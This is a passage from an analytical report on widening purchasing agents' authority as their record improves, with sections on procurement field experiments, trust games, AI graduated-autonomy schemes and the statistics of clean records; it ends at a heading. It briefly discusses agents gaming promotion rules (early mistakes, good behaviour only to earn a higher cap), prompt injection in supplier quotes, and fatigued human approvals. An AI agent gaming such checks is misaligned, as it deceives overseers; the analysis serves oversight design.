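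*The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2008), an earlier version of their argument, points to a better remedy by making an exception for investors who have specific knowledge of a manager's strategy. A firm can often get this knowledge about an agent's purchases by reading the contracts. When a contract is signed, the firm can then deduct an amount from the agent's score for any protection the agent gives up. In the example, deducting $1,500 a month for the missing guarantee would turn the apparent saving of $1,000 into a loss of $500, and the firm would not have to wait for the supplier to fail.

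The firm can charge only for risks it has thought of and can roughly price. If its list covers missing guarantees but not shared suppliers, an agent looking for low prices may sign twenty contracts with companies that all depend on the same factory. Each contract could be well below the spending cap and look sound to a reviewer who reads it on its own.

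## What evidence from people shows

Field and laboratory experiments test parts of the theory on people who don't fully match its assumptions. The theory assumes that agents calculate exactly how each decision affects their future, and that the principal supervises them in the principal's own interest. Real purchasing officers calculate less exactly, and their supervisors have aims other than the principal's.

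### More freedom for buyers in Punjab

*The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Bandiera, Best and colleagues, 2021) reports a field experiment with the government of Punjab, Pakistan. Each government office there has a procurement officer who collects quotes and buys supplies. Before the officer can pay a supplier, the district branch of the Accountant General's office has to approve the paperwork. The branch can ask for more documents and hold up the payment.

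The researchers randomly divided 688 offices into four groups, and 587 took part. One group got more autonomy, another performance pay, a third both and the last neither. Officers with autonomy received about $1,000 in cash (roughly a tenth of the average budget) to spend without prior approval. A checklist limited the documents that the Accountant General could demand for their other purchases. Performance pay was a bonus of up to two months' salary for officers whom a committee ranked highly on value for money.

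The data cover more than 21,000 purchases of 25 standard goods, such as printing paper and cleaning products. Autonomy lowered prices by 8–9% without officers switching to cheaper varieties. Performance pay alone lowered prices by about 3%, which could be due to chance.

This experiment tests the basic trade-off between freedom and control, but it does not test either reason for widening discretion over time. Officers received autonomy by lot, so they could not earn it, and their records did not affect who received it.

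### When the supervisor is part of the problem

In the single-purchase model, the principal sets the limits herself, but in Punjab another agent, the Accountant General's office, was in charge of the controls. Some of its branches left many approvals until the last month of the fiscal year, just before unspent budgets lapsed, which gave them power over officers who needed to pay their suppliers.

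Bandiera and colleagues rated each branch by the share of its approvals that came in the last month of the year before autonomy began. Where the share was below 22%, autonomy made no difference to prices. Under the slowest branches, where the share was highest, it lowered them by up to 20%. Performance pay, by contrast, lowered prices by about 6% under fast branches and had no effect under slow ones, where officers had little control over what they paid. The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the average effect.

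They explain the pattern with a model in which both officers and monitors can be good or bad, and illustrate it with assumed prices for the same item.

| | No monitor | Good monitor | Bad monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good officer | 100 | 100 | 135 |
| Bad officer | 123 | 113 | 138 |

If half the officers are bad, the average price is 111.5 without a monitor, 106.5 with a good one and 136.5 with a bad one. Monitoring then lowers the average price only if fewer than one in six monitors is bad. A firm that makes its purchasing software wait for a manager's approval should therefore check how the approval affects prices, as well as how biased the software is.

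Late payment explains only part of the saving, since suppliers would have had to charge 242% interest a year for the delays to account for all of it. Officers with autonomy also spent 16% more time on procurement, and Bandiera and colleagues estimate that this extra time explains 62% of the fall in prices under slow monitors. Software has no other duties competing for its time, so a firm should not expect the same gain from it.

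The officers' survey answers also fit the theory that agents protect their record at the principal's expense. Many more officers said that incomplete paperwork would severely harm their careers than said overpaying would. An officer who believes this has good reason to buy from a supplier whose documents are in order, even if another is cheaper.

After the end of the year, auditors could still examine the cash purchases of officers who had been given autonomy. Bandiera and colleagues see an advantage in checking afterwards, because an officer has less reason to bribe a monitor who cannot block the purchase. They also looked for signs that autonomy had made extremely high prices more common, and found none.

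### Why discretion raised prices in Hungary

*Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement* (Szucs, 2024) reaches a much less favourable conclusion. A Hungarian reform let public buyers use a procedure with more discretion for contracts below a certain value. Buyers manipulated contract values to stay below the threshold and avoid an auction. Szucs finds that discretion raised prices, led buyers to choose less productive contractors and benefited firms with connections. These estimates rely partly on a model of buyers' choices, whereas the Punjab estimates come from a lottery.

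In *Discretion and political favoritism*, Celis Galvez, Titl and Schotanus (2025) studied Czech construction contracts around the 2012 and 2016 changes to thresholds similar to Hungary's. They found that contracts clustered, as they had in Hungary.

The results may differ because the two reforms removed different controls. Officers in Punjab were freed from a monitor who could delay payment, but for most purchases they still had to collect three quotes and take the cheapest. Hungarian buyers could skip the auction, which would have made it harder to favour a particular firm. In the Punjab model, removing a control lowers prices if the control is worse than the buyer at keeping them down, and raises them if it is better. Many monitors in Punjab seem to have been worse at this than the officers, while the Hungarian auctions were apparently better at it than the buyers.

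Another difference is that the researchers in Punjab assigned discretion at random, whereas a buyer in Hungary could obtain it by setting a lower contract value. Buyers with a favoured firm in mind had the most reason to do so. Bandiera and colleagues warn that a similar problem could arise in Punjab over time, because a job with more autonomy might attract officers who want to exploit it.

The type of purchase may also matter. An inflated price for printing paper is hard to hide, but a buyer can more easily defend an expensive contractor when the work is complicated. Neither study tests these explanations against each other.

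The Hungarian result suggests that an agent could evade a spending cap. If purchasing software may sign contracts up to $10,000 on its own, it can avoid review of an $18,000 order by splitting it in two. The firm can prevent this by applying the cap to the software's total purchases from each supplier over several months, though the software could still divide the order between suppliers.

### Authority that follows experience

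The US federal government bases its buyers' authority partly on their experience. These buyers, called contracting officers, need a warrant, which the Federal Highway Administration defines as a written appointment for a qualified employee. According to SamSearch, a commercial guide to the purchasing rules, the warrant must state any limits on the officer's authority that are not already in law or regulation. A warrant can cap how much the officer may spend.

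Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the U.S. government's purchasing rulebook, the official who appoints a contracting officer considers how large and complex the purchases will be (*1.603-2 Selection*, 2026). The official also considers the candidate's experience, training, education, business acumen, judgment, character and reputation. The regulation does not base the officer's warrant, which is the authority to sign contracts, on a score.

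The Department of Defense adds firmer conditions in its *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 1* (2026). An officer who handles contracts too large for simplified purchasing normally needs a bachelor's degree, the required contracting courses and at least two years in a contracting job. The experience requirement doesn't depend on how well the officer bought during those years, so the appointing official has to judge that.

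Warrants to sign contracts have more to do with learning about the agent than with rewarding him. His courses and experience are better evidence of his competence than of whether he will favour a friend's company once he can sign larger contracts.

Officials can withdraw an officer's warrant to sign contracts if the officer moves to another post, leaves the government or performs unsatisfactorily, according to SamSearch's *FAR 1.603-4—Termination* (2026). They normally do so by letter, unless the certificate provides for automatic termination. They cannot backdate the withdrawal, so it does not undo the officer's authority to sign earlier contracts. A firm that reduces its purchasing software's authority would need a similar rule, or suppliers might hesitate to deal with the software.

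The government is now rewriting these rules. A comparison by the law firm Crowell & Moring shows that the new text moves warrants from subpart 1.6 of the FAR to subpart 1.4 and calls for delegating decisions to the lowest level the law allows. The White House budget office (OMB, 2026) announced formal proposals in June, with two more packages to follow. The rules describe how officials grant authority, but they are not evidence that officers with larger warrants make better purchases.

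### Starting small in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments match the theory of starting small more closely, because the stakes can rise as two people learn about each other. In *Building rational cooperation on their own*, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2018) had pairs play the same game twice. In each play, both players could keep some tokens or give their partner three times as many. The pair had a fixed total to divide between the two plays. If they staked 4 tokens in the first play, each could keep 4 or give 12, and in the second each could keep 6 or give 18.

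The study combines five earlier sessions, in which a computer randomly divided the stakes between two plays, with three new ones in which the players proposed the division. Each session had 22 people, who changed partners after every pair of plays. With both methods, pairs earned most when the second play had about 60–67% of the stakes, or one and a half to two times as much as the first. In theory, a larger increase does worse because good behaviour when little is at stake, as in a very small trial purchase, reveals little about a partner.

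Players became more likely to start small as they gained experience. In the two sessions with 20 rounds, 36% typically proposed smaller stakes for the first play in the first six rounds, and 54% did so in the last six. Over the last ten rounds, pairs who set their own stakes earned about 10% more than pairs whose stakes the computer set, partly because they avoided very uneven divisions. They also earned more than the other pairs when the stakes were fairly balanced, perhaps because players could learn something about their partners from the stakes they proposed.

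The gain was small compared with what was possible. Pairs who set their own stakes earned about 27 tokens between them in those later rounds. They would have earned 20 if both had always kept their tokens and 60 if both had always given them away.

This experiment mainly tests learning about a partner, because nobody could reward or punish anything after the second play. Either player could also betray the other, whereas a firm usually worries about betrayal by its agent.

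In *Building trust*, Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (2021) used a game more like delegation. A sender, in the position of the principal, chose how much to trust a receiver, who could then either return the trust or keep more for himself. In one version the sender could choose no, low, medium or high trust, and in the other only no trust or high trust. After each round, the same pair had a 75% chance of playing another.

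The researchers ran 48 sessions with 684 students in Vienna and Konstanz. One in eight receivers was a computer that always returned the sender's trust. In one setting, another three in eight were computers that never did. The table shows joint earnings on a scale where 0 means no trust and 1 means full cooperation.

| Setting | Gradual trust possible | All or nothing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
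| Baseline | 0.332 | 0.456 | Gradual trust did worse |
| Betrayal costs the sender more | 0.266 | 0.314 | Not significant |
| Cooperation earns the sender less | 0.380 | 0.384 | Not significant |
| Cooperation earns the sender less, and three in eight receivers always betray | 0.130 | 0.012 | Gradual trust did better |

Gradual trust helped only when betrayal was so likely that senders would otherwise rarely have trusted anyone. In the baseline, a sender who never trusted could expect 96 points from a match. High trust from the start was worth 224 points with a receiver who always returned it and 72 with one who betrayed her at once, so it had the higher expected score if the chance of a trustworthy receiver was above about 16%. Most senders were willing to take that risk when they couldn't take a smaller step. When they could, many spent the early rounds at low stakes and gave up some of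 the gains from cooperation.

The receivers bore most of this cost. In the baseline, they earned significantly less when gradual trust was possible, while the senders' earnings did not differ significantly. In the setting with the most betrayal, gradual trust prevented most of the senders' losses, but they still earned no more than if they had never trusted anyone. A firm may therefore like a slow schedule more than its suppliers or software vendor do, and its case for one is strongest when it has good reason to distrust the agent.

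The experiment is also a reason for caution about a record built at low stakes. In the first round of the baseline game with gradual trust, 59% of the human receivers reciprocated low trust, but only 24% reciprocated high trust. Receivers also tended to be more trustworthy in the all-or-nothing game, so offering a small amount of trust may itself have changed how they behaved.

An earlier study of gradual trust also had mixed results. *Incremental Approaches to Establishing Trust* (Kurzban, Rigdon and colleagues, 2008) compared investments that could grow in small steps with a single investment, investments that could only shrink, and unrestricted investments.

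### The missing experiment

None of these experiments randomly assigned a rule that widens an agent's authority as its record improves. Bandiera and colleagues assigned autonomy regardless of the officers' records. In the laboratory experiments, either the players chose the stakes or a computer drew them at random. Comparing federal officers with large and small warrants would not show the effect of such a rule, because officials may give large warrants to people who were already better buyers.

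A direct test could divide purchasing officers into three groups. The first would keep a fixed spending cap. The second would get a higher cap after a year of good audits, and the third would get the same increase at the same time whatever the audits found. All the officers would know their group's rule from the start. If the second group made better purchases than the third during the first year, the chance to earn more discretion would have motivated them.

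The third group would show how well a record can predict later purchasing, because its officers would have no need to behave well to get the higher cap. The researchers could compare the purchases that officers with good and bad first-year audits made after the cap rose. They could also compare officers with equally good audits in the second and third groups. If those in the second group made worse purchases under the higher cap, some of them had probably behaved well only to get it.

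## How current schemes widen the authority of AI agents

Some software companies already publish rules for giving an AI agent more permissions as its record improves, an approach known as graduated autonomy. One of the most detailed examples is *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* (2026), from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS. The proposed design is built on products AWS sells, and AWS reports no results from it.

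### A score and four levels

Under the design, software gives each agent a score from 0 to 100 for its last 50 actions. Accuracy makes up 25% of the score, efficiency 15%, and safety, consistency and compliance 20% each. Safety means staying within permitted tools and boundaries, consistency means using tools in the same pattern as before, and compliance means reasoning before acting and obeying guardrails. The score determines which of four levels the agent can reach.

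| Level | Score range | Score needed to enter | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–40 | None | Read and list information |
| 2 | 41–70 | 46 | Make changes, with human approval for high-risk ones |
| 3 | 71–90 | 76 | Execute and modify, while the system flags anomalies |
| 4 | 91–100 | 96 | Anything, with review only afterwards |

Every agent starts at level 1, however well it did in tests. To move up, it must keep its score above the entry mark for the whole 50-action window, but it moves down as soon as its score drops out of its level's range. An agent that enters level 3 with a score of 76 can drop to 72 and stay at that level. If it drops to 70, it moves down and has to get back to 76 to return. This five-point margin stops an agent near a boundary from repeatedly switching levels.

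A weighted average can hide a serious fault. An agent with zero for safety and full marks for everything else would score 80, well within the range for level 3. AWS therefore sets a separate minimum for safety, though it suggests no figure, and demotes any agent that falls below it. The system also demotes an agent when it detects a prompt injection, which is text meant to give the agent new instructions covertly. A supplier could hide such text in a quote, so an agent might lose its level because of an outsider's actions.

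Human judgement affects the score through rejections. If operators reject 30% of the actions an agent proposes, its safety score cannot exceed 70 and its total score cannot exceed 94. That total is too low to enter level 4, but an agent already there can stay unless the safety minimum is above 70.

The system also slips a few test cases with known answers into the agent's work, and checks which tools it uses and in what order. Whenever somebody changes the agent's prompt, configuration or tools, the new version has to pass a release test that includes attempts to trick it. A single unauthorized tool call during those attempts fails the test. A gateway outside the agent enforces the permissions, so they hold even if the agent ignores its instructions. If one agent delegates to another, the lower of their two levels applies.

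A firm would have to adapt this design before using it for purchasing. AWS appears to count each tool call as an action. If a purchase takes ten calls, 50 actions are only five purchases, which is probably too few to show much about an agent's reliability.

The agent's first record contains no purchases, because at level 1 it can only look things up. AWS does not say whether an agent must complete a new window at each level. If not, 50 flawless price lookups could meet the entry thresholds for all three higher levels at once. A firm could close this gap by requiring a new window at each level, made up of the kinds of action that level newly allows.

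A good score does not show that the agent got a good deal either. An agent that always bought from the same expensive supplier without asking for a second quote would look consistent, and it might score higher on efficiency because it took fewer steps. The accuracy measure compares results with expected outcomes, so it would reflect the high price only if the firm had included an expected price.

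### Promotion one skill at a time

In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026) propose giving an agent a separate level of authority for each skill. The agent starts by watching a professional work. It then writes drafts that a supervisor reviews in full, later produces outputs that take effect once approved, and finally acts alone under monitoring. For example, a purchasing agent could reorder printer paper alone while still needing a manager's approval to buy any machine.

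Once the agent is producing drafts, its promotion depends mainly on its correction rate, the share of its outputs that a person had to correct. The rate must be below a fixed ceiling and lower than it was three windows earlier. If the firm has a reliable automatic measure of quality, enough outputs must pass that too. A person must then authorize the promotion on the record. The system demotes the agent automatically when its correction rate rises too far or its work becomes too unfamiliar.

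If the ceiling on the correction rate is 5%, an agent whose rate runs 10%, 8%, 6% and 4% over four windows qualifies for promotion. An agent that never needed a correction does not qualify, because its rate has not fallen. The rule suits agents that start badly and improve, but it holds back those that were good from the start. It also gives agents an incentive to make a few mistakes early on.

The correction rate also depends on the reviewer. Suppose one draft in ten needs correcting in every window. If the reviewer checks every draft in the first window but only three in ten by the fourth, the recorded rate falls from 10% to about 3%. The agent then meets both conditions without having improved. Weber and Taneja recognize this danger and recommend occasionally planting cases to check that reviewers are still paying attention.

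A manager who must sign off on a promotion may know something that the numbers leave out, for example that next year's contracts will be much harder. But her signature adds little if she is also the reviewer who stopped reading the drafts. And if the firm wants promotion to act as a reward, its promise is weaker when she can refuse for any reason than when promotion is automatic.

Weber and Taneja ran a small pilot with 40 to 60 prompts per condition, in which one language model graded another's answers. The pilot tested ways of improving the answers. It did not test whether the promotion rules pick the right agents.

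### Levels without a rule for earning them

Other frameworks describe levels of autonomy but not how an agent would earn them through its track record. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role. The user can be an operator who directs the work, a collaborator who shares it, a consultant who gives advice when the agent asks for it, an approver who signs off consequential actions, or an observer who can only watch and, in an emergency, switch the agent off.

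Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as a design decision, separate from what the agent is able to do. For example, the same purchasing software could suggest suppliers to a buyer or sign contracts while the buyer watches. The framework has no rule for moving a user from approver to observer after the agent has performed well.

The closest they come to such a rule is a proposed test in which an agent first tries a set of tasks without help. The user then helps a little more in each round until the agent reaches a target success rate, and the amount of help it needed indicates its level. An outside body could then certify the highest level at which the agent may operate, and the developer would have to renew the certificate after changing the model, prompts, tools or setting. The certificate would rest on test results rather than a track record of real work.

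At ExxonMobil, people choose each AI system's level of authority case by case. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) first assess what a system can do, which sets an upper limit, and then decide how much of that to allow, based on the possible harm and whether anyone could undo it. They hold two working systems one level below their limits. One repairs gaps in drilling data, and a supervisor approves its consequential repairs because a bad one can corrupt other data. The other only advises engineers on oil wells, partly because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once it is down the well.

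Zheng and colleagues allow for raising an agent's level as confidence grows, but they set no threshold. Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents*, also want evidence of safety before an agent advances through four stages, but they don't say how much. The ExxonMobil approach adds something that a score based only on past results would miss. For example, a purchasing agent with a perfect record on orders the firm could cancel may still be unfit to sign contracts that the firm can't cancel.

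### Limits in payment systems

A firm can also limit a purchasing agent through the payment system. Google has contributed its Agent Payments Protocol, AP2, to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards group. Kaushik, the group's chief technology officer, describes payments in which agents act within rules that people set beforehand.

Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the rules for an agent's purchases take the form of a mandate, a digitally signed permission. When the user will not be present for the purchase, he first approves an open mandate that sets the limits. The agent then chooses what to buy and signs a closed mandate for that exact purchase. The merchant and the payment provider check that the purchase fits the limits before it goes through. They must use ordinary code for this check rather than a language model, so the agent's arguments cannot affect the result.

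AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the available limits on payment, including a range for each amount, a total budget, a list of permitted sellers, a range of dates, and how often the agent may use the mandate. A firm could allow up to 12 monthly purchases of at most $200 each, with a total budget of $1,000. Five purchases of $200 would exhaust the budget, but any money the agent doesn't spend in March is still available in April. This gives a patient agent some reason to hold back, as the spending account did in an earlier section. Unlike that account, the budget doesn't grow, so an impatient agent would still rather spend now.

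None of these limits rises with the agent's record, but AP2 lets developers define new kinds of limit, and one of these could depend on past results. Whoever verified the payment would then need proof of those results, which a firm may not want to share. It would be simpler for the firm to sign a larger mandate next time.

*Shared payment tokens*, from the payments company Stripe, describes a token that lets a seller charge a buyer's payment method without seeing the card number. Stripe's *Create a SharedPaymentIssuedToken* shows the fields for the seller, currency, maximum amount and expiry time. The agent's side creates the token and sets the maximum, so the token mainly limits what the seller can take. It limits the agent only if someone else controls what the agent may put in it.

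Stripe's *Agentic commerce* recommends that firms using purchasing agents start with low-stakes purchases and require human approval above a threshold based on their risk tolerance. It also warns of "authorization creep", in which an agent's access grows as developers add new abilities. An agent can gain discretion this way without anyone reviewing its record.

Mastercard's *Encoding trust* (2026) describes tokens that limit an agent's purchases by seller, category, amount and time. In one example, a restaurant group lets an agent spend less than $3,000 a week on fresh ingredients from approved suppliers. When the agent tries to buy a discounted bundle, the token allows the vegetables but blocks the spirits and knives, and the manager gets a request for an exception. In another, a finance director can narrow or suspend her agent's authority at any time. Mastercard says that permissions can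 change as conditions change, but it describes no rule that widens them after good results.

Dakota, a smaller payment company, sets stricter conditions for widening an agent's mandate than for narrowing it. A recognized signer must approve any change. Removing a seller is always allowed, but adding one requires a ceiling on total spending or on the number of payments. Without such a ceiling, each seller has its own budget, so an agent with $10,000 for each of three sellers could spend $30,000. Adding a fourth seller would raise that to $40,000, even though nobody had approved a larger total.

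In all these payment systems, a person or firm decides when to raise the limit. A firm could still connect them to a scheme like AWS's by basing the size of an agent's next mandate on the agent's level. Demoting the agent would not shrink a mandate the firm had already signed, so the firm would also have to block the agent's access to payments. AP2 reduces this problem by recommending that mandates expire as soon as the task allows.

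### How users loosen control

Most people who give an AI agent more freedom do not follow a written scheme. The best data come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Claude Code asks for approval before each action by default, but users can turn on automatic approval for all actions. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned it on in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with around 750.

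Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic suggests that experienced users had moved from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when something went wrong. A user who approves every action has less need to interrupt.

These figures don't show whether users gave more freedom to agents that had done better work. Anthropic suggests that trust builds up gradually, but it also points out that some users may have changed a default setting they never liked. People who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start and kept using it for that reason.

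They also contain little about purchasing. Software engineering made up nearly half of the agent activity that Anthropic measured through its service for developers, while finance and e-commerce each made up no more than a few percent. Programmers can often test code before they use it, but a firm may not find out for months that a contract was bad. Consumers also seem reluctant to let agents buy things for them. In a survey of 26,000 people that Mastercard cites, only 9% were open to an agent purchasing on its own, even within limits they had set.

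The firm may learn little from approvals alone. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites a report that Claude Code users approve 93% of its requests. This could be because nearly all the requests are sound or because people stop reading them. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), developers who found supervision more demanding were also more likely to say they approved code they did not fully understand.

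Habitual approval is a problem for any scheme that counts approvals as evidence. If operators approved 93% of a purchasing agent's requests out of habit, the rejection rule from AWS would cap its safety score at 93, but its total score could still reach 98.6, above the 96 it needs for full access. *Hedwig* (Shukla, 2026) describes a programming agent that adjusts its own autonomy according to how users respond to it. Such an agent has to distinguish users who approve its work because they are satisfied from those who approve it because they are tired.

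People also care about how much damage an agent could do. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 81% of respondents said they were more likely to grant permission when the agent's access had clear bounds. *From Delegation to Action Approval* asked developers what would make them grant more autonomy. Reliability came up in 66% of answers, and requests for limits, visibility or a way to undo mistakes came up in 59%. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for scientific work whose operators have not yet let agents take any kind of action at the highest of its three levels. The agents must ask before changing files outside the user's project, because this could alter their own permissions.

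### What each rule could achieve

Most of these rules make more sense as ways to learn about an agent or limit its mistakes than as ways to motivate it. AWS describes agents as earning permissions, but its gateway hides the tools an agent can't use at its current level, so the agent may not know what it could earn.

The table compares how each rule could serve the two purposes. The motivation column assumes that the agent knows the rule and cares about its future permissions.

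| Rule | Source | How it could motivate the agent | How it could help the firm learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start at the lowest level | AWS | Leaves the most to gain | Limits losses at first, but lookups reveal little about purchases |
| Hold the score for a whole window | AWS | Makes one good action worth little unless others follow | Requires more evidence before promotion |
| Demote immediately | AWS | Makes misconduct costly | Makes sense if one failure is strong evidence or could do great harm |
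| Require five extra points to enter a level | AWS | Makes a lost level harder to regain | Stops small chance changes from moving the agent |
| Plant test cases | AWS | Raises the risk of getting caught | Shows how the agent handles situations that rarely arise |
| Test each new configuration | AWS | Does little | Catches some faults before release |
| Promote skill by skill | Weber and Taneja | Ties each reward to the work that earned it | Stops easy work from counting as evidence about hard work |
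| Require a falling correction rate | Weber and Taneja | Can reward early mistakes | Shows improvement, but overlooks agents that were good from the start |
| Require a human signature | Weber and Taneja | Weakens the promise of promotion | Adds knowledge that the score leaves out |
| Fix a total budget | AP2 | Rewards restraint while unspent money remains available | Limits losses while the firm gathers evidence |

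## How much a clean record can prove

Suppose a purchasing agent makes 50 purchases, the same number of actions that AWS looks at, and every one passes review. The firm can calculate how often the agent might still fail. The calculation assumes that the agent neither behaves well in order to gain discretion nor avoids difficult purchases to protect its record.

### The failure rate that remains possible

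If an agent fails on a share p of its purchases, and each purchase is independent of the others, it gets through n purchases without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. By a common convention, the firm rules out any failure rate that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate it cannot rule out solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is close to 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this shortcut to surgeons who have seen no complications in a series of more than 30 patients.

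| Clean purchases | Highest failure rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

Some schemes let an agent act alone after ten clean approvals. Taneja and Weber develop a tool that controls agents' permissions, and they proposed promoting agents skill by skill. In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), they point out that ten approvals cannot distinguish an agent that never fails from one that fails about a quarter of the time (25.9%). They add that 25.9% is not the chance that the next action fails. That chance is one in 12, or about 8%, if the firm began by treating every failure rate as equally likely.

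### Passing by luck

An agent that fails on 5% of its purchases has about an 8% chance of completing 50 without a failure. Suppose a firm tries out 100 agents, of which ten fail on 0.1% of purchases and 90 fail on 5%. About nine or ten of the reliable agents and seven of the unreliable ones will complete 50 purchases without a failure, so roughly four in ten of the agents with clean records will be unreliable.

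Luck matters even more if the firm looks only at the latest 50 purchases, because an agent gets another chance whenever an old failure drops out of the window. On average, an agent with a 5% failure rate needs about 240 purchases to produce 50 clean ones in a row, and fails about 12 times along the way.

Taneja and Weber use the same formula to estimate how much work their own rule creates for reviewers. The rule requires 59 clean approvals in a row to show that the failure rate is below 5%, and the count restarts after each rejection. An agent that fails exactly 5% of the time would need about 392 approvals to qualify. They treat this workload as a drawback of the rule, but restarting the count also means that an agent with too high a failure rate will eventually qualify if it keeps trying. The firm can prevent this by keeping old failures in its estimate. Taneja and Weber consider doing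 so, but for now they prefer a count that anyone can check.

### How much evidence a higher cap needs

Some failures are worth accepting if the agent's freedom saves more than they cost. The firm should raise the cap when

expected gain per purchase > failure rate × loss per failure.

Suppose checking a purchase of any size costs the firm $5 of a manager's time, and the manager would catch every failure. Suppose also that each purchase is as large as the cap allows and that a failure loses all the money. Skipping the check then saves the firm money if the agent fails on less than 5% of purchases with a $100 cap, or less than 0.1% with a $5,000 cap.

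| Cap | Break-even failure rate | Clean purchases needed, using the average estimate | Clean purchases needed, using the 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 5% | 18 | 59 |
| $1,000 | 0.5% | 198 | 598 |
| $5,000 | 0.1% | 998 | 2,995 |

At ten purchases a week, the agent could meet the stricter standard for a $100 cap in six weeks, but it would need almost six years for a $5,000 cap. More evidence is needed because the possible loss rises with the cap while the saving stays at $5. If checking a $5,000 purchase cost $250, both caps would need the same evidence. Checking is also worth less if the manager is careless, and the break-even rates double if she would catch only half of the failures.

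The third column uses the average of all the failure rates the agent might have, weighted by how likely each now seems. If the firm began by treating every rate as equally likely, this average is 1/(n + 2) after n clean purchases. The firm can then justify a cap of $5 × (n + 2), which is $260 after 50 clean purchases and rises by $5 with each further one.

The average is the right number for a decision based on expected gains and losses. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show how a cautious bound can mislead. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Her estimated chance of having the disorder was 5.3% using the average estimate of the false-positive rate, but only 1.8% using the 95% upper bound, so the cautious figure made the disorder look less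 likely.

A firm can make a similar mistake when it compares a new agent with an experienced buyer. Suppose the buyer has failed on 3% of a large number of purchases, while the agent has made 50 without a failure. The agent looks worse than the buyer if the firm uses the 95% upper bound on the agent's failure rate, which is 5.8%, but better if it uses the average estimate, which is 1.9%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that comparisons become incoherent when people mix the two methods.

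The average depends heavily on what the firm believed at the start. Another standard starting assumption, which puts more weight on very low and very high failure rates, cuts the estimate after 50 clean purchases from 1.9% to about 1%. Winkler and colleagues recommend starting from what is known about similar cases. If similar agents fail about 1% of the time, and the firm gives that knowledge the same weight as 100 purchases, it can justify the $100 cap immediately. The $5,000 cap still needs about 900 clean purchases.

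The rule also assumes that the firm can afford the losses. Taneja and Weber calculate that an agent with a failure rate of only 0.5% has a 99.3% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 unsupervised actions. Their tool never lets an agent perform 13 of its 33 kinds of action alone, because those actions can't be reversed, however good the agent's record is. A firm might treat a payment large enough to bankrupt it the same way.

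### When 500 purchases are not 500 trials

The bound counts each purchase as a separate trial, but one hidden fault can affect many purchases. Suppose an agent misreads every price after a supplier changes the layout of its quotes, and the layout can change at most once a month. A clean year is then only 12 trials of that fault, even if the agent made thousands of purchases. The chance of such a change could still be as high as 22% each month.

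Running more copies of the same model adds less evidence than it seems to. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), copies of one model tended to get the same questions wrong, with an average correlation of about 0.68 across four model families. At that correlation, ten copies are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and 100 copies are worth less than 1.5. A firm that has ten copies of a purchasing agent each handle the same 50 orders learns little more than it would from one copy. It learns much more if the copies handle 500 different orders, but any shared fault may appear in all ten at once.

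Checking an agent with a different model helps less than a firm might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that more accurate models tend to make similar mistakes, which also affects models that grade other models' work. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) cautions that such agreement need not come from a shared fault, since two unrelated models may both fail a question simply because it is hard. In either case, a firm whose agents have handled only easy purchases has not seen what they do with hard ones.

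If only 20 of an agent's 1,000 clean purchases cost more than $1,000, the firm has just 20 trials of large purchases, and the agent's failure rate on them could still be as high as 13.9%. The other 980 are evidence about large purchases only if the agent handles large and small ones in much the same way.

### How consistent agents are

Even an identical task can turn out differently the second time. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on 15 models, running each agent five times on every task. One set of tasks covered general research and the other simulated airline customer service. They switched off deliberate randomness in the models' answers wherever they could.

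They score each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. The score is 1 if all five runs agree, 0.36 if one differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which includes the team's corrected results, lists average scores from 0.55 to 0.87. So even the most consistent agent succeeded in some runs and failed in others on between 14% and 20% of tasks, and the least consistent did so on between 47% and 70%.

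The models date from March 2024 to May 2026, so current ones may do better, but reliability improved much less than accuracy over that period. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violation in the airline tasks. In Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem*, a vendor's own test of 18 models, the best model solved 52% of routine business tasks on all five attempts.

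Suppose an agent handles a certain kind of contract correctly four times in five. A firm that sees one such contract will probably see a success, and it would have to run the same case 14 times to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure. If the agent always treated the same case the same way, those reruns would be wasted, and the firm would learn more from new kinds of contract. Rabanser and colleagues consider a consistent agent easier to manage because it fails on a fixed set of tasks. Once the firm knows which tasks those are, it can send them to a manager and let the agent handle the rest.

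### When the firm cannot recognise a failure

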